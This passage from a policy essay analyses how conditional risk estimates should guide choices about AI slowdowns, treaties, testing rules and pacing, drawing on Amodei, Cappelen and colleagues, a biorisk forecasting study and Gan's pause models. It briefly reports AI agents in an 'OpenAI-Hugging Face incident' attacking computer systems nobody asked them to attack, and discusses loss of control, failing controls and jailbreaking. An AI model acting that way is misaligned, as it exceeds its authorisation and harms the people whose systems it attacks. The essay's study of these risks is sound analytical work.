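Governments often adopt several measures together, and the combined effect is rarely the sum of the separate effects. The slowdown in the earlier example cost 20 and removed 60% of the risk. Suppose a government adds testing rules that cost a further 2 and remove a tenth of the remaining risk. The two measures together remove 64% of the original risk. On their own, the testing rules were worth their cost at any risk above 2%. Added to the slowdown, they remove only another 4% of the original risk, so the threshold rises to 2 / (1,000 × 0.04),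 or 5%. The expert who puts the risk at 5% would want the rules on their own but is indifferent to adding them to the slowdown.

Other measures work better together. Cappelen and colleagues discuss monitoring the scarce, specialised chips used to train large models as one way to enforce a ban. A ban might achieve little if nobody can check compliance, and monitoring might achieve almost nothing without a limit to enforce. An analyst who considered each alone could reject both and miss a useful combination. But a government could combine five measures in 32 ways, counting the choice to adopt none, and no expert will give careful estimates for all of them. The list needs only the combinations that somebody would seriously propose.

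Waiting and then acting is also an option. Suppose a government adopts testing rules now and will impose the moratorium later if new evidence shows that the 50% expert is right. By then, the moratorium can remove only half of the risk instead of 60%. The expected loss is 47 if the 5% expert is right and 402 if the 50% expert is right (250 from the remaining risk, 150 from the moratorium and 2 from the rules). A government that gives the experts equal weight therefore expects a loss of 224.5 under this plan, compared with 249.5 if it adopted testing rules and never reconsidered, and 260 if it imposed the moratorium at once.

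The advantage depends on how much the delay reduces the moratorium's effectiveness. If a delayed moratorium would remove less than 40% of the risk, it would no longer be worth imposing when the evidence came in. The plan also depends on somebody acting on the evidence. An entry of this kind should specify what finding triggers the next step, who decides that the trigger has been met, and whether the legal power to act already exists.

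Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is a company's plan to wait and then act. To estimate the risk under this plan, an outsider would have to know what evidence would convince the company to stop and how far along its competitors would be by then.

### Two experts and a treaty

Once the options are listed, experts can estimate the risk under each. A single overall figure can't replace these conditional estimates, because it combines judgements about how dangerous AI would be under each policy with judgements about which policy governments will choose.

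Suppose that two experts agree that the risk of catastrophe is 50% without an international treaty and 5% with one. The hopeful expert thinks that a treaty is 95% likely. The doubtful expert thinks that it is 5% likely. If q is the chance of a treaty, then:

overall risk = q × (risk with the treaty) + (1 − q) × (risk without it)

The estimated risk is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.25% for the hopeful expert and 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 50% = 47.75% for the doubtful expert.

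Both experts estimate that the treaty would cut the risk from 50% to 5%. Their overall estimates, about 7% and 48%, differ by 40.5 percentage points only because they disagree about how likely the treaty is to come into force. Readers who saw just the overall estimates in a newspaper would take one expert for an optimist about AI and the other for a pessimist. A government whose own choice will settle whether the treaty comes into force doesn't need the experts' predictions about that, only their estimates of the risk with and without it.

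The treaty removes nine-tenths of the risk. If adopting it means a loss of 150 and a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, both the hopeful and the doubtful expert expect a loss of 500 without the treaty and 200 with it, so both should favor it. An analyst who put their headline figures into the formula for the switching point would give the wrong advice. By that formula, the treaty is worth adopting at any risk above 150 / (1,000 × 0.9), or 16.7%. The headline figures fall on either side of that threshold, so the analyst would report a decision-relevant disagreement and expect the hopeful expert to oppose the treaty.

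The hopeful expert's estimate of 7% is low only because the expert expects a treaty. A government that decided a 7% risk was tolerable and left the talks would face a risk of 50%.

Matching headline figures can be just as misleading. Suppose two other experts both put the risk at 26%. One thinks that the risk is 50% without a treaty and 2% with one, and that a treaty is as likely as not. The other thinks that the risk is 26% with or without a treaty. On the first view, a treaty prevents an expected loss of 480, while on the second it prevents nothing.

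Some well-known estimates are of this mixed kind. The philosopher Toby Ord has explained that the figures in *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's future, already allow for people taking the risks seriously and responding. His figures for business as usual would have been substantially higher, but he thought they would overstate the chance of a catastrophe actually happening. That is a good reason to leave them out of a forecast, but they would be more useful to a government deciding whether to respond.

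The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has separated the two judgements more clearly. In July 2026 it proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the proposal, explain that he offers this "Plan A" as a recommendation to governments, not a prediction of what they will do. His team puts the chance that Plan A or something like it will happen at 5% to 20%. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry it out. A government considering the plan can compare that 15% directly with his estimate for the most likely alternative, since the difference is how much the plan would reduce the risk.

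### When the forecast includes a ban

Cappelen and colleagues explicitly include the chance of a ban in their calculation, so a reader can take it out. They describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful AI systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason.

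The paper treats these as four layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the science succeeds, times the chance that no ban follows, and so on, with each chance estimated assuming the earlier layers have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. "Destruction" here includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years, so these figures cannot be compared with estimates for the next decade.

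The paper calculates the overall risk for several imaginary forecasters. The "alignment fan" relies mostly on AI systems having harmless goals, and the "cultural plateau fan" relies mostly on a ban. The final column below is each overall risk divided by the chance that the ban fails, which removes the ban from the calculation.

| Imagined forecaster | Chance of a ban | Overall risk | Risk with no ban |
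|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 20% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The cultural plateau fan and the pessimist differ by almost 18 percentage points in their estimates of the overall risk, but by only 4.5 points in their estimates of the risk without a ban. A government deciding whether to ban the research would therefore get much the same warning from both. The strong optimist's estimate is ten times higher without a ban than overall, but still very low.

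However, a government can't take the effect of a ban directly from this model. The paper defines the ban as effective and lasting for thousands of years, so the risk under it is zero. No government can choose such a ban. It can pass a law or sign a treaty, but others may later break or repeal it, so the government needs to estimate the risk after it does so with those possibilities included.

Today's choice may also affect whether a ban comes later. The paper describes accidents as one of the most plausible routes to a ban, because they could persuade people that AI is dangerous and give governments an occasion to agree to one. In its hypothetical example, safety technology stops a system in 2030 that could have destroyed a small city. Nobody sees a reason to halt research, and by 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. On this argument, a measure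 that prevents accidents might make a later ban less likely.

The paper calls the size of this effect difficult to estimate, and it does not conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. It gives little reason to oppose testing rules, whose benefits in preventing accidents are much easier to foresee. Still, an expert who estimates "the risk under testing rules" should say whether later governments remain free to do more, and how the rules might affect what those governments do.

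The paper compares humanity's prospects to a series of tosses of biased coins. Amodei rejects a similar image, that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He therefore asks how to build it, as well as whether to. His objection does little to weaken the survival-stories model, since people can change the bias of each coin, and the paper recommends different safety strategies for doing so. It does count against treating the final probability as a fact about AI that no policy could change.

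Accepting this point about the dice doesn't commit anyone to Amodei's views on policy. Halting development is also a choice that would change the risk. Amodei opposes a halt for other reasons. He considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, values AI's potential benefits, and believes that developers can build it safely. He does want to slow down, and he outlines legislation that combines risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control of the pace at the frontier. To compare this package with a halt, experts would have to estimate the risk under each. His statement that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is a conditional estimate without a number.

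### A study that asked for conditional estimates

Researchers have asked for estimates of one kind of AI risk in roughly the form a policymaker needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, could help people cause an epidemic. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Fifty-nine per cent of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

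The event was specific. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what LLMs could do. For some of these, they also estimated it with safeguards in place. The median expert's answers included these:

| What the experts were to assume | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
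| LLMs match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and to guard against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The other would have major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests.

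The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, because both assume that AI has given half of non-experts the same ability. The 1.5% was the answer to a different question. The safeguards lower the median from 1.25% to 0.4%, a drop of 0.85 percentage points, or about two-thirds of the risk without them. That fraction approximates r in the expected-loss formula, although the difference between two medians need not equal the reduction that the median expert would expect.

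The study describes its policies specifically enough for experts to estimate their effects, but a single government may be unable to adopt the whole package. That government could require screening by companies in its own territory, but in the scenario, major economies do so. A country acting alone would want a separate estimate, since buyers might order from companies abroad.

The institute's 0.3% baseline is the experts' overall forecast, not an estimate of the risk under existing policies. It therefore includes their guesses about how capable AI would be by 2028 and what anyone would do about it. Some of those guesses soon turned out to be wrong. Most participants expected that LLMs would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

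When o3's result came in, the 0.3% was out of date, but readers could use the 1.5% that the experts had already given for this case. This is a practical advantage of conditional estimates. The result is also a warning for anyone planning to wait and then act. A government that had chosen this test as its trigger, and had expected years to prepare, would have needed to act at once.

The test result did not settle how much LLMs help in a real laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters saw the results of a randomised trial on that question by a group called Active Site. Most slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

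### Asking about the effect of a policy

A conditional estimate can still mislead if the condition gives the expert a clue about the rest of the world. An expert told that LLMs had passed a virology test by early 2026 would infer that AI was advancing quickly, and might raise their estimate of the risk of an epidemic because of other abilities LLMs probably had. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may therefore include much more than the effect of the skill the test measures.

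Ord distinguishes two reasons that estimates of climate risk have fallen. Efforts to cut emissions have lowered the risk itself, and evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than people feared has shown that the risk was smaller all along.

The same confusion can affect estimates for a treaty. An expert asked to imagine that a treaty is in force in 2030 might suppose that a terrible AI accident had frightened governments into signing it, as in the accident route that Cappelen and colleagues describe. The expert might then put the remaining risk at 20%. The same expert might say 5% if asked to suppose that governments sign the same treaty next month, with everything else as it is today. A government deciding whether to sign next month needs the 5% estimate. If it used the 20%, it would attribute to the treaty the dangers that led governments to sign it.

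The safeguards question in the biological study is close to the one a government needs answered. Experts were asked to assume that AI had already given non-experts the ability to make the virus, and then to estimate the risk with the safeguards added. Because that ability was held fixed, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is better evidence of the safeguards' effect than the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is of the effect of passing the test.

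## Where people with different risk estimates agree on policy and where they part

The public debate about AI is a rough test of the claim that the available policy options determine which disagreements matter, because many of the same people have taken part for years while the policies under discussion have changed. When those policies were mostly reporting and testing rules, people who disagreed deeply about the danger often supported the same ones. In 2026 companies and legislators began to propose slowdowns and bans, and some of that agreement ended.

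### Policies that would help even at negligible risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who expect AI to change the world gradually, doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of human extinction from AI well enough to guide policy. They make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that no past event is similar enough to base an estimate on, and that nobody has a trusted model of technology and government to calculate one from, as forecasters do for asteroid impacts. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

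A forecaster's record does not help much either, because someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can still have an excellent one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In the expected-loss formula, such a policy has a cost c of zero or less, so nobody has to settle p first. This standard is so demanding that the testing rules in the earlier example would fail it because of their small cost, even though the 5% expert and the 50% expert both want them.

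### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people cooperate on a practical question and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. Such agreements suit cases where the deeper disagreement is hard to settle and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one example. They were writing about two groups of researchers, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with more powerful future systems. They warn that if the two groups quarrel in public, policymakers may start to treat both as interest groups.

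People with different risk estimates can still agree on a strong policy. Stix and Maas recount that technical and social scientists united against anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, and that their work helped bring about the 1972 ABM Treaty. They needed a specific policy that all of them preferred to the alternatives.

Kapoor and Narayanan later looked for policies of this kind with Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who disagree with them about almost everything to do with AI's long-term future. Kokotajlo's group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Members of both groups spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI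 as Normal Technology*.

The statement is frank about how far apart they are. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The median dates that three authors of *AI 2027* gave for its arrival were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. But both groups supported these measures:

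- Fund research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act on human values and expectations, and build controls that would work even if that research failed.
- Keep today's AI systems from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and data centres, on their own.
- Require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors examine their systems during and at the end of training, and protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
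- Build enough technical expertise in government to follow what the industry is doing.
- Help useful AI spread through the economy, partly so that defenders can use it against threats such as cyberattacks.
- Watch for rapid AI progress inside a company that keeps it secret, and get information about capabilities and safety incidents to the public quickly.

The list contains no pause, no treaty and no limit on the pace of development. The statement is only modest evidence of how widely such agreement extends, because it was written to find common ground and a handful of people cannot represent everyone who disagrees about AI. It does show that people whose expectations about the technology differ by decades can still agree on a long list of policies.

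The two sides expect different results even from the measures they both support. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues all want controls that don't depend on alignment, but *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. This disagreement doesn't affect whether governments should pay for the controls, but it would matter a lot if a government wanted to rely on them instead of slowing development.

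The two groups disagree about whether to slow AI development. Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a slowdown that would postpone superintelligence until 2040, while Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay, tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development. The proposal of a slowdown was enough to produce this disagreement, without either side having to change its forecast.

Both groups agree that life would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, so much of their dispute about a slowdown is about whether it will. They are working together on measurements that might show early which future is coming. The results would change very little if a government could choose only from the shared list, but they might be very useful if it could also choose a slowdown.

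### When the agreed measures are too weak

People can all accept a measure even if some of them think it falls hopelessly short. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay was happy to support policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. The reader added that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

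In the earlier example, the expert who estimates the risk at 50% votes for testing rules when the alternative is no new policy, though she would much prefer the moratorium. An observer who saw only her vote might think the rules satisfied her.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that drastic action has downsides too. If a catastrophe could kill billions of people, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development, so an estimate with no method behind it could lead a government to impose an enormous sacrifice. Some people would also lose much more than others. A government that restricted the open release of AI models, for example, would have to justify the restriction to the people and companies who benefit from those models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants such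 limits has to justify the risk estimate behind them.

The essay is right that a mistaken moratorium could be very costly. In the example, a mistaken moratorium has a larger regret than wrongly keeping to testing rules, though slightly different figures would reverse the order. The essay's argument rests mostly on the burden of proof, which excludes costly policies until the evidence of high risk convinces almost every reasonable person. With this kind of danger, such evidence may not arrive in time, as the essay acknowledges at the start.

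Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, the size of the risk hardly matters, because a policy that has other drawbacks and makes a catastrophe more likely is a bad choice however likely the catastrophe is. To change their minds about a moratorium, someone would have to persuade them that it would have different effects, because a better forecast of extinction would not be enough.

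### How the options widened in 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including his company, Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on work. These measures were not enough, he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible." Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so Amodei feared that detailed rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He expected disclosure to supply the evidence for better rules later. People with high and low risk estimates could both accept that reasoning.

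By June, Anthropic's CEO thought the risks had arrived. He wanted the government to require testing and audits of the most advanced models and to be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) also reported. He compared this to the regulation of aircraft.

Once a regulator can block a release, people need to know how good its tests are, because poor tests may lead it to keep a safe and useful product off the market or approve a dangerous one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made this objection in November to a later version of Amodei's plan. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, and that companies might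 continue dangerous work with official approval. They take the risk at least as seriously as Amodei does, but disagree with him about how much of it testing would remove.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as moderating when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI above a specified level of capability. The letter called for international pacing, but the project suggests it may be better to start with US rules and extend them abroad. It argues that American limits would also slow China, partly because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

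Two people who agree about the risk can disagree about limits in one country because they expect different responses from its rivals. If China slows down too, a national limit removes more of the risk than its domestic effect alone, but it may remove very little if China continues at full speed and takes the lead.

In September Amodei adopted the letter's phrase as the title of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that companies must slow down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because a swarm of AI agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on progress,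 and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones where possible. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe.

Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because he did not know what anybody would do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to prevent such behaviour seemed like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

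This is a change in r, the share of the risk that a slowdown removes. If a pause removed no more of the risk than testing rules did, even someone certain of catastrophe would have no reason to accept its greater downsides. So a person could have rejected a pause in 2023 and support a slowdown now without having changed their estimate of the danger. Asking what researchers could achieve in a year would help settle a dispute with that person.

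As part of the slowdown, Amodei's November essay proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to develop further frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that safety work would be exempt. Regulators could also block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, though the essay doesn't specify the thresholds. Anthropic will wait only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

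Two days later, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated how much time the rule would gain, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

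At the same ratio, a 90-day wait would gain about 189 days, and gaining a full year would take a wait of nearly six months, or possibly longer, because each day of waiting gained less in the 60-day case than in the 14-day one. The exact figures are not very reliable, since they come from a single model of a process that nobody has observed from start to finish. But they suggest that the proposed wait would gain much less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

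The main question is therefore how long the wait should be. Someone who thinks the risk is low might consider four months more than enough, while Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast" and said the plan would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Both could vote for 60 days if the alternative were no wait at all. As with other policies that come in degrees, we can use regret to judge which differences in length are worth arguing about.

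OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. The proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the limits could rise as safeguards improve and as people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor what a model does.

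This proposal concerns both risk and values. OpenAI warns that people may be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if they designed it to follow human intentions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, says society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Suppose two people agree that such a system would almost certainly never hurt anyone. One thinks losing control of humanity's future would be a catastrophe in itself, while the other would gladly hand difficult decisions to a wise machine. They would set different limits, and evidence about the chance of extinction would not resolve their disagreement.

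OpenAI also wants common standards because a company that is cautious alone loses ground to its rivals. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A rule that also bound its rivals would reduce that disadvantage, so a company could support the rule and still be reluctant to take the same step alone.

Sanders and Casar's bill would impose a temporary pause and permanently ban superintelligence, which goes further than either company. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compared merely slowing down to easing off the accelerator while driving toward a cliff.

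The pause and the ban depend on different questions. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe if companies built it now, but only 1% after thirty more years of research, might support the pause and oppose the ban, because the ban would give up the benefits of a technology that had become much safer. Yampolskiy, who thinks that people can never permanently control a superhuman system, has reason to support both. The case for the ban depends on whether the risk will fall with time, which can't be judged from an estimate for the next decade. In practice, the two policies differ less, because a later Congress can repeal a permanent ban.

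### People who fear the risk but oppose a pause

Amodei takes the danger seriously enough to ask for laws that would restrain his own company, but he rejects a pause because of rival states, AI's benefits and his belief that developers can make AI safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks him which of these reasons he is relying on, and whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties.

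Asking Amodei whether he would support a pause under a hypothetical enforceable treaty is a good way to find out what he and supporters of a pause disagree about. If he said yes, their disagreement would be mainly about rival states and whether anyone could enforce a pause on them. If he said no, the argument would have to be about AI's benefits or the prospects of building it safely. Mowshowitz suspects that he would say no.

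Any of the three reasons could lead the 50% expert in the example to oppose the moratorium without lowering her estimate of the risk. If rival states carry on, the moratorium might remove too little of the risk to be worth its cost, as in the earlier case of a state acting alone. If she thinks the lost benefits double its cost to 300, the switching point rises from 29.6% to 59.6%, which is above her estimate. If careful development under testing rules removes 40% of the risk instead of 10%, at the same cost, the switching point rises from 29.6% to 74%.

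The benefits of AI matter a great deal to Amodei. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone with these expectations will think that a year's delay means more people die of diseases AI could have cured. Someone who expects little benefit or harm from AI would see less harm in a pause but also less need for one. The belief that AI will soon be very powerful can lead a person to think both that the risk is high and that a pause would sacrifice a lot, so a risk estimate alone is a poor guide to who will support a pause.

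Concern about China can support opposite policies. Donald Trump has cited the danger that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. He argues that this would protect the American lead and give companies room to be more careful. With export controls as an option, anyone who expects them to work can accept a slowdown at home that might otherwise seem reckless.

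Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei about China all year. Huang was due to appear before a Senate committee on 3 December, a month before Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. If lawmakers then consider a slowdown, whether they think export controls would hold China back may matter more than whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or 50%.

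## What published models say about when a pause or treaty is worth its cost

Amodei came to favour a slowdown because he changed his mind about what safety research could achieve in the extra time. The earlier example assumed that a moratorium would remove 60% of the risk, without explaining how. Several economists and philosophers have built models that calculate the reduction from assumptions about safety research, rival countries and the people who die while the world waits. The modellers chose the inputs, sometimes guided by surveys or forecasts, and nobody has measured what a pause would do. The models are most useful for finding which assumptions change the answer.

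### What a month of waiting buys

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one AI company as it moves from a system that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger systems, and safety research. A regulator can leave the company alone, order a pause, fix how it divides its computing power, or cap the risk in any month.

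The danger at any moment is a hazard, meaning the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it yet:

hazard = (danger of having the current system + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

The hazard halves each time S, the stock of safety knowledge, rises by about 0.69. A pause removes the danger of moving to a stronger system, but the current system remains dangerous, so waiting still adds some risk. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% probability.

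The benefit of a short pause, per month, is then:

hazard saved = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard during a pause. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so the first month of a pause lowers total hazard by about 0.117. In this model, a 12-month pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

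That last figure reflects a judgment by the AI Futures Project rather than a finding from the model. The project had estimated that a system of risk caps, enforced by outside assessors, would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan represented that system as a 12-month pause and chose the value of m that would produce 40%. The model's new results come from applying the same m to other policies. For example, a 12-month pause leaves a risk of 15% if the company also moves the computing power it was using for capability research into safety.

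A pause can lower or raise the risk depending on when it begins. With safety research at its usual level, a pause that begins after month 15.9 raises the risk, because by then the company has a dangerous system and little hazard remains that new knowledge could reduce.

Changing the initial risk estimate cannot reverse the pause's effect in the same way. If the danger were smaller by the same proportion at every stage, A and w would shrink together, and a pause would help on the same dates. With the danger scaled this way, the 12-month pause lowers a full-speed risk of 50% to about 22.5%, and one of 5% to 1.9%. Both experts should therefore expect the pause to reduce the risk if they accept Gan's figure for m, but they can still disagree about whether the reduction is worth the cost. The pause removes 55% of the higher risk and 63% of the lower one, so the fixed share r in the earlier switching-point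 formula is only an approximation.

### A cap on danger and a deadline for delay

The regulator in this model wants to guarantee that the hazard never exceeds 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a halted leader.

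Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. S must therefore reach at least ln 57, or 4.05, before the company finishes:

minimum time = ln(hazard without knowledge / ceiling) / fastest possible monthly learning

If the company put all its computing power into safety, it would gain 0.236 a month and need 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the original 18 plus 12). But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan's fitted value, even 30 months would be too short, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

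At 69% or more, Gan has a plan that keeps them. The company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can do its planned research with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. The question is open between 57% and 69%.

If one expert thinks safety research is as productive as the fitted value and another thinks it is half as productive, they disagree about whether the regulator can make these promises at all. Gan finds that a lower full-speed risk would leave the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged, but this is because the model's ceiling falls with the risk. If the regulator kept the ceiling at 4.9%, the minimum productivity would drop from 57% to about 47% for a full-speed risk of 50%, and to about 11% for a risk of 5%. So whether the risk estimate matters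 depends partly on how the regulator writes the rule.

Evidence about the productivity of safety research also affects how much value customers lose. A regulator who can rule out only values below 69% of the fitted productivity needs the full year of learning, with all spare computing power going to safety afterwards. Customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. A regulator who can rule out anything below the fitted productivity can use a plan with 7.5 months of learning. Customers then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the remaining risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

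Gan reports the lost services and the risk separately and doesn't say how to weigh one against the other, but the formula for expected loss can combine them. If the full-speed risk were 5%, the plan that gives up fewer services would cut it to about 0.3%, and would be worth adopting if a catastrophe were at least nine-tenths as bad as losing five years of AI services. If the risk were 50%, the plan would be worth adopting even if a catastrophe were less than a tenth as bad as that loss. If lost services are the plan's only drawback, anyone who thinks permanently losing control of AI would be worse than going without it for five years should choose the plan on either estimate.

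### When to take the pause

In Gan's basic scenario, it is best to pause immediately. But if the productivity of safety research triples as AI improves, and half of what people learn from the early systems doesn't apply to the final ones, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. A pause that starts then reduces the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for one that starts immediately. If only one of these changes is made, the best starting date is still at or close to the beginning.

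Amodei's comparison with studying bacteria to understand human psychology implies that both changes are real and large. People who share his estimate of the risk might still want to pause earlier if they think lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones.

A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power accumulates during the pause, so the company afterwards moves through the most dangerous stages faster and spends less time at each. This result assumes that doubling the speed of an advance only doubles the monthly danger from advancing. If the danger more than doubled, as people who worry about a sudden leap after a pause expect, the benefit could disappear. Changing the model's numbers would not reveal this, because the assumption is built into the equation for the hazard.

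The ceiling's effect also depends on what is held fixed. Suppose safety research is only half as productive as the fitted value. If the full-speed risk is still 75%, the ceiling raises it by 6.6 points, because the company spends many more months with dangerous systems. But less productive safety research might also make full-speed development more dangerous. If the underlying hazards are held fixed instead, the full-speed risk is 93.5% and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1%. An expert who learns that safety research is less productive than the fitted value therefore has to decide whether their original risk estimate already allowed for that.

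### Pausing alone and pausing together

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country that starts six months behind. Both countries can race, the leader can pause alone, or both can pause. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader:

follower's progress = its own research + 10.6% of the gap each month

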